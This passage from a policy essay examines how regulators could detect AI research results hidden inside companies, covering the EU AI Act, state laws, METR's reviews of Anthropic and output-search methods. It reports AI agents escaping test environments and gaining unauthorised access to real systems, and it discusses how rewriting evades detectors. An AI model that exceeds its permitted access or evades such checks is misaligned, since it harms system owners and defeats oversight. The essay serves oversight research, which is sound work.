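Two other provisions of the EU's AI Act exempt research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service. Article 2(6) excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper interpret both narrowly, arguing that Article 2(8) covers only work done before a system is deployed, even internally, and that Article 2(6) is for systems such as models built for safety experiments. On their reading, a company that uses AI to speed up the development of its commercial models should not qualify.

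The European Commission reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers take a broader view of the law's exemption for research, arguing that it covers such testing.

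The Commission may soon have to take a position, since it plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December 2026, according to a December 4 Bloomberg report cited by Reuters. Since August 2 it has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The investigations concern hacking, but their outcome could determine how far the Commission can look into any internal research. A system built only to do mathematics or chemistry fits the wording of Article 2(6) better than an agent that writes a company's software. A general-purpose model that employees also use for ordinary work would fit less well, and both October results came from general research models.

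### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper found three weaknesses that the laws share to different degrees. One is unclear scope, since both state laws require companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. It could refer to how long employees have used the model, how much they use it, or how much the company relies on it. The Claude session that found the 3SUM algorithm was a single run of 16 million tokens, which would hardly count as extensive use under any of these definitions.

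Another weakness is that the laws are suited to products that stay the same between assessments. A released model has versions and release dates, but a company can retrain an internal model, connect it to new tools or make specialised copies of it at any time. California and New York ask for quarterly reports, and the EU's Code calls for updates after material changes, but the company largely decides which changes are material. A discovery can also be made and published between reports. Anthropic says its model's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was published ten days after the model produced it.

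The last weakness is that regulators depend on companies for the information they need to start asking questions. Users, journalists and competitors examine a model when a company releases it, but not while it is used only internally. The proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights (the learned parameters), but officials would first have to know which developer to ask. The law's main sanction, a ban on deployment, would apply only when a model left the company.

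The reports cover only the risks specified by law, and this is the weakness that matters most for detecting a hidden AI source. Better definitions and more frequent reports would give officials more information about models they already know about, but would not widen the range of risks covered.

### What METR learned from inside Anthropic

Outside reviewers have recently seen more than any of these laws require companies to show. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the company's models as of July 15, including an unreleased one that it calls Model 2. The evaluation group METR then reviewed the report's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. (A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend.)

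In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with that conclusion as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

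The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have been too reassured and would have had no way to know it.

But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from that report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. The review was about the harm that models might do, so it gives no information about research results that had left the company. The report's assessment stopped at July 15, so it could not have covered a model that Anthropic started using later, even if that model had found the October results.

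METR had much better access for a second project. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. The team saw internal performance scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks.

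Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. That explanation no longer works when internal models are included.

Outsiders can't fully check the team's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. METR agreed in a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

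An earlier review shows how a hidden source could mislead even a careful evaluator. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. It found the company's evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion, partly because there were no public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field. This reasoning is sensible for a public model, because many users would notice such an ability and talk about it. But if an internal model's results appeared under other people's names, the absence of public reports would be almost no evidence that the model lacked this ability.

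### Can a company's chosen evaluator be a check on it?

METR's access depended on the company's consent. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and METR's employees are too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

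These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but the October review shows that a group without legal authority can still publish unwelcome conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also describes a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The more serious problem for detecting a hidden source is that a company could decline to take part.

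In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks much of the talk of verification and auditing is premature, because auditors check claims against a standard and AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

Claims about research results would be easier to check because they do not depend on a theory of how AI might escape control. If a company stated that its models gave no unpublished results to outside researchers that quarter, an auditor could compare the statement with messages, contracts and stored outputs. No law now requires a company to make such a statement.

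### Insiders

Employees could reveal a hidden source without waiting for an audit. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for concerns, with monthly updates on any investigation. But Kwon and Casper note that the protections apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A mathematician who prepared proofs for outside authors would probably not qualify. Legislators also removed contractors from the protections, according to the California State Assembly analysis. New York's law has no equivalent provisions.

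A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to interpret what insiders report. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety.

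Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell which of these accounts is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company can have good reasons to discipline people who mishandle secrets, even when they are talking to an approved evaluator. But whichever account is true, employees at any AI company might be discouraged from reporting something, especially if it was unclear which contact was allowed.

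A hidden source of many results would still have many potential witnesses. If n people know a secret and each has an independent chance p of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose an operator gives results to 20 outside groups of three people each. If each person has a 1% chance of talking in a year, the chance of a leak is 45% in one year and 95% over five. If each has a 0.1% chance, the chance of a leak is 6% in one year and 26% over five. These figures are correct only if each person's chance of talking is independent of the others', which is doubtful because one well-publicised dismissal or a strict contract can deter everybody at once. GCHQ kept its discovery of public-key cryptography officially secret for more than two decades.

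Silence from insiders is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing to report. Leaked documents, however, could reveal who operates the AI, which comparing proofs cannot do.

### What computing capacity shows

Outsiders can learn a lot about an AI company's computing power without its help. They can use building permits, grid connections and satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much electricity a data centre uses, then divide that by the power each chip needs to estimate the number of chips. If a site supplies 150 megawatts to its computers and each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, the site can run about 100,000 chips.

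The research group Epoch AI published a similar estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026). It compared Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less computing per unit of energy. An analyst who counted only megawatts would therefore overestimate the computing capacity of a site with Huawei's chips.

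Such estimates can help rule out operators. An organisation without access to a large data centre is unlikely to have trained a leading model by itself, although it might have rented computing power or obtained a model that someone else trained. The estimates can't show what an organisation with enough capacity is doing, because a building used to train a chatbot looks the same from above as one used to search for drugs.

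Discoveries may also need too little computing for oversight bodies to notice. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it writes. If the model behind the 3SUM session had a trillion active parameters (an invented figure), 16 million tokens would take about 3.2 × 10^19 operations. That is about one three-millionth of the training threshold in SB 53. A chip doing 10^14 useful operations a second could do them in under four days.

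Suppose an operator wanted twenty such results a year and needed 1,000 sessions for each. The 20,000 sessions would take about 1.8 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, so the programme would use 0.2% of its capacity. The true figure could be many times higher or lower, but even at ten times this amount, nobody could detect the programme from satellite images or electricity bills.

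### Records that would help

To find a hidden source, an oversight body would need records from inside companies. The most basic is a register of capable internal models that describes what each one can do and gives the date employees first used it. California and New York decide which models to cover by training compute, which is relatively easy to define. But a specialised chemistry model might need far fewer than 10^26 operations and still produce important results. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties should depend on what a system does, such as whether it does work the organisation relies on. This would cover more of the relevant models, although regulators would have to trust companies' descriptions unless they could inspect the systems.

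The body would also need an account of how much computing goes to training, customer service, AI research, and research in other fields. The calculation above suggests that research in other fields might be a tiny share of the total. The account would be useful for details that the October papers left out, such as how many sessions on open problems had failed.

A third record would list results that the company had passed to outsiders, with dates, recipients and terms. For the 3SUM proof, the entry would include the algorithm, the transfer in September 2026, the confidentiality agreement and the offer of compensation. One such entry would be unremarkable, but twenty in a year, followed by papers that didn't mention AI, would be direct evidence of a hidden source. The oversight body could check the list against publishers' submission records and, for inventions, against a register of who really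 owns each patent.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a more general set of company disclosures in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. For each, it considers the benefits and risks of disclosure and how to reduce the risks. Companies could use the scheme for public documents and the private reports required under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code.

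A register and an account of computing would fit naturally in the capabilities and usage categories. But the proposal focuses mainly on models that automate AI research. A body looking for hidden discoveries would also have to ask about mathematics, medicine and engineering, and about where the results went. This would add little to a form, but it might be controversial because the body would be asking about a company's successes as well as its dangers.

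### Searching a model's stored outputs

The most useful evidence would be the internal model's outputs. Outsiders have no sample of them, but the model's operator could search those it had kept. Krishna, Song and colleagues tested this kind of search in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023).

In this method, the operator stores each text its model produces. When somebody submits a suspicious text, a program finds the most similar stored text, by comparing either the words or lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning, and scores the similarity. If the score is above a threshold, the program reports that the model probably produced the text. The operator sets the threshold in advance by running human-written texts through the same search and seeing how high they score.

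Krishna and colleagues built a database of 15 million model outputs and had another model paraphrase some of them. Searching the database identified 80% to 97% of the paraphrased texts, depending on the setting, while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written ones. The search worked because paraphrasing changes a text's meaning less than its style. Sadasivan and colleagues later found in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that repeated rewriting makes this kind of search less reliable. The models and texts of 2023 were also much simpler than today's, and neither study tested research proofs that experts had rewritten.

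If the 2023 figures held for a shortlist of 200 breakthroughs, 20 of them from the hidden source, the search would find 16 to 19 of the 20 and wrongly flag about two of the others. That would be far better than any test of style. But the chance of an accidental match grows with the size of the database. With 32 times as many stored texts, each equally likely to match by accident, the share of human texts wrongly flagged would rise from 1% to more than a quarter (1 − 0.99^32). The operator could require a closer match, but would then miss more of the breakthroughs that came from the hidden source.

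A match would still need interpretation. An investigator should check that the stored output is older than the paper, since a model asked to summarise a published proof will produce something very similar. The prompt matters just as much. If a researcher pasted in a finished argument and asked for better English, the model only edited it. If the prompt contained just the problem and the output contained the main idea, the model probably supplied that idea. Stored prompts would often show which of these happened, whereas word counts and detectors applied to published papers could not.

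Anthropic has already searched its records on a much larger scale for a different purpose, to find cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts led staff to three incidents but left out a set of transcripts that should have been included. Staff noticed the missing set in August, while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident in it.

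Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others as serious.

This makes it hard to argue that searching a large archive is impractical. It also shows that a search is only as complete as the collection it covers, and that an outside request can expose a gap. Unlike internet access, though, an idea in a rewritten proof leaves no definite signs in a transcript. An oversight body might want to use its own software for the second stage, so that it doesn't rely only on a company's model to assess that company's transcripts.

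The 3SUM and Exponential Time Hypothesis papers would be a good test of output search on real research. Anthropic knows which sessions produced the original proofs, if it kept them, and experts thoroughly rewrote the proof for the 3SUM paper. A tester could hide those sessions among millions of others and see whether a search starting from the published papers finds them. Running the same search on papers by people who solved similar problems without the model would show how often it gives false matches. Storage should not be an obstacle, since 16 million tokens of plain text take up only about 64 megabytes. If companies also watermarked their internal models' text, the mark could confirm some matches.

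### Power to check, and what it would cost

These records would be of little use if a company could leave things out unnoticed. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has an independent way to verify what companies submit. An oversight body would need the power to enter offices, question employees and compare the declared records with what it found, as nuclear inspectors do. It would also need penalties that a rich company would take seriously. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would get information sooner but would not establish regular inspections.

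Companies would reasonably object that inspectors could expose trade secrets. A description of an internal model or a failed experiment could save a competitor months of work. Kwon and Casper reply that regulators in banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals already handle confidential information. This requires secure facilities and expert staff, which an emergency services office may not have. Outside authors also want secrecy before publication, because someone else could take credit for a leaked proof. To protect them, a company could first file a cryptographic hash of each result and hand over the full text only if an inspector asked for it.

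Privacy is a bigger problem for public models, whose stored chats include customers' medical questions, legal documents and unpublished research. An oversight body could avoid most of this problem by searching only internal models, which only employees and a few partners can use. If it had to search customers' chats, for example to find unconnected groups that had used the same public model, the company could run the query and return only a score and a date. Inspectors would need stronger justification, perhaps a court order, to read the chats themselves.

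Collecting the records in one place would also create a target for spies. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models. The essay nevertheless argues that the US government should require companies to disclose more about their most capable internal systems, along with their security plans. It would be safer to keep the archive of stored outputs at the company and check suspicious papers against it there.

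Oversight bodies would still be unable to reach some operators. SB 53 doesn't require internal-use reports from companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The state laws may also become weaker. Mowshowitz describes a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would override significant parts of state law while adding some federal rules.

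Foreign operators are even harder to oversee. American officials can estimate how many chips Huawei has at Horinger, but they can't search the outputs of the models that run there. If a state used its own model to supply results to its universities, it would be both the model's operator and the only authority able to inspect it.
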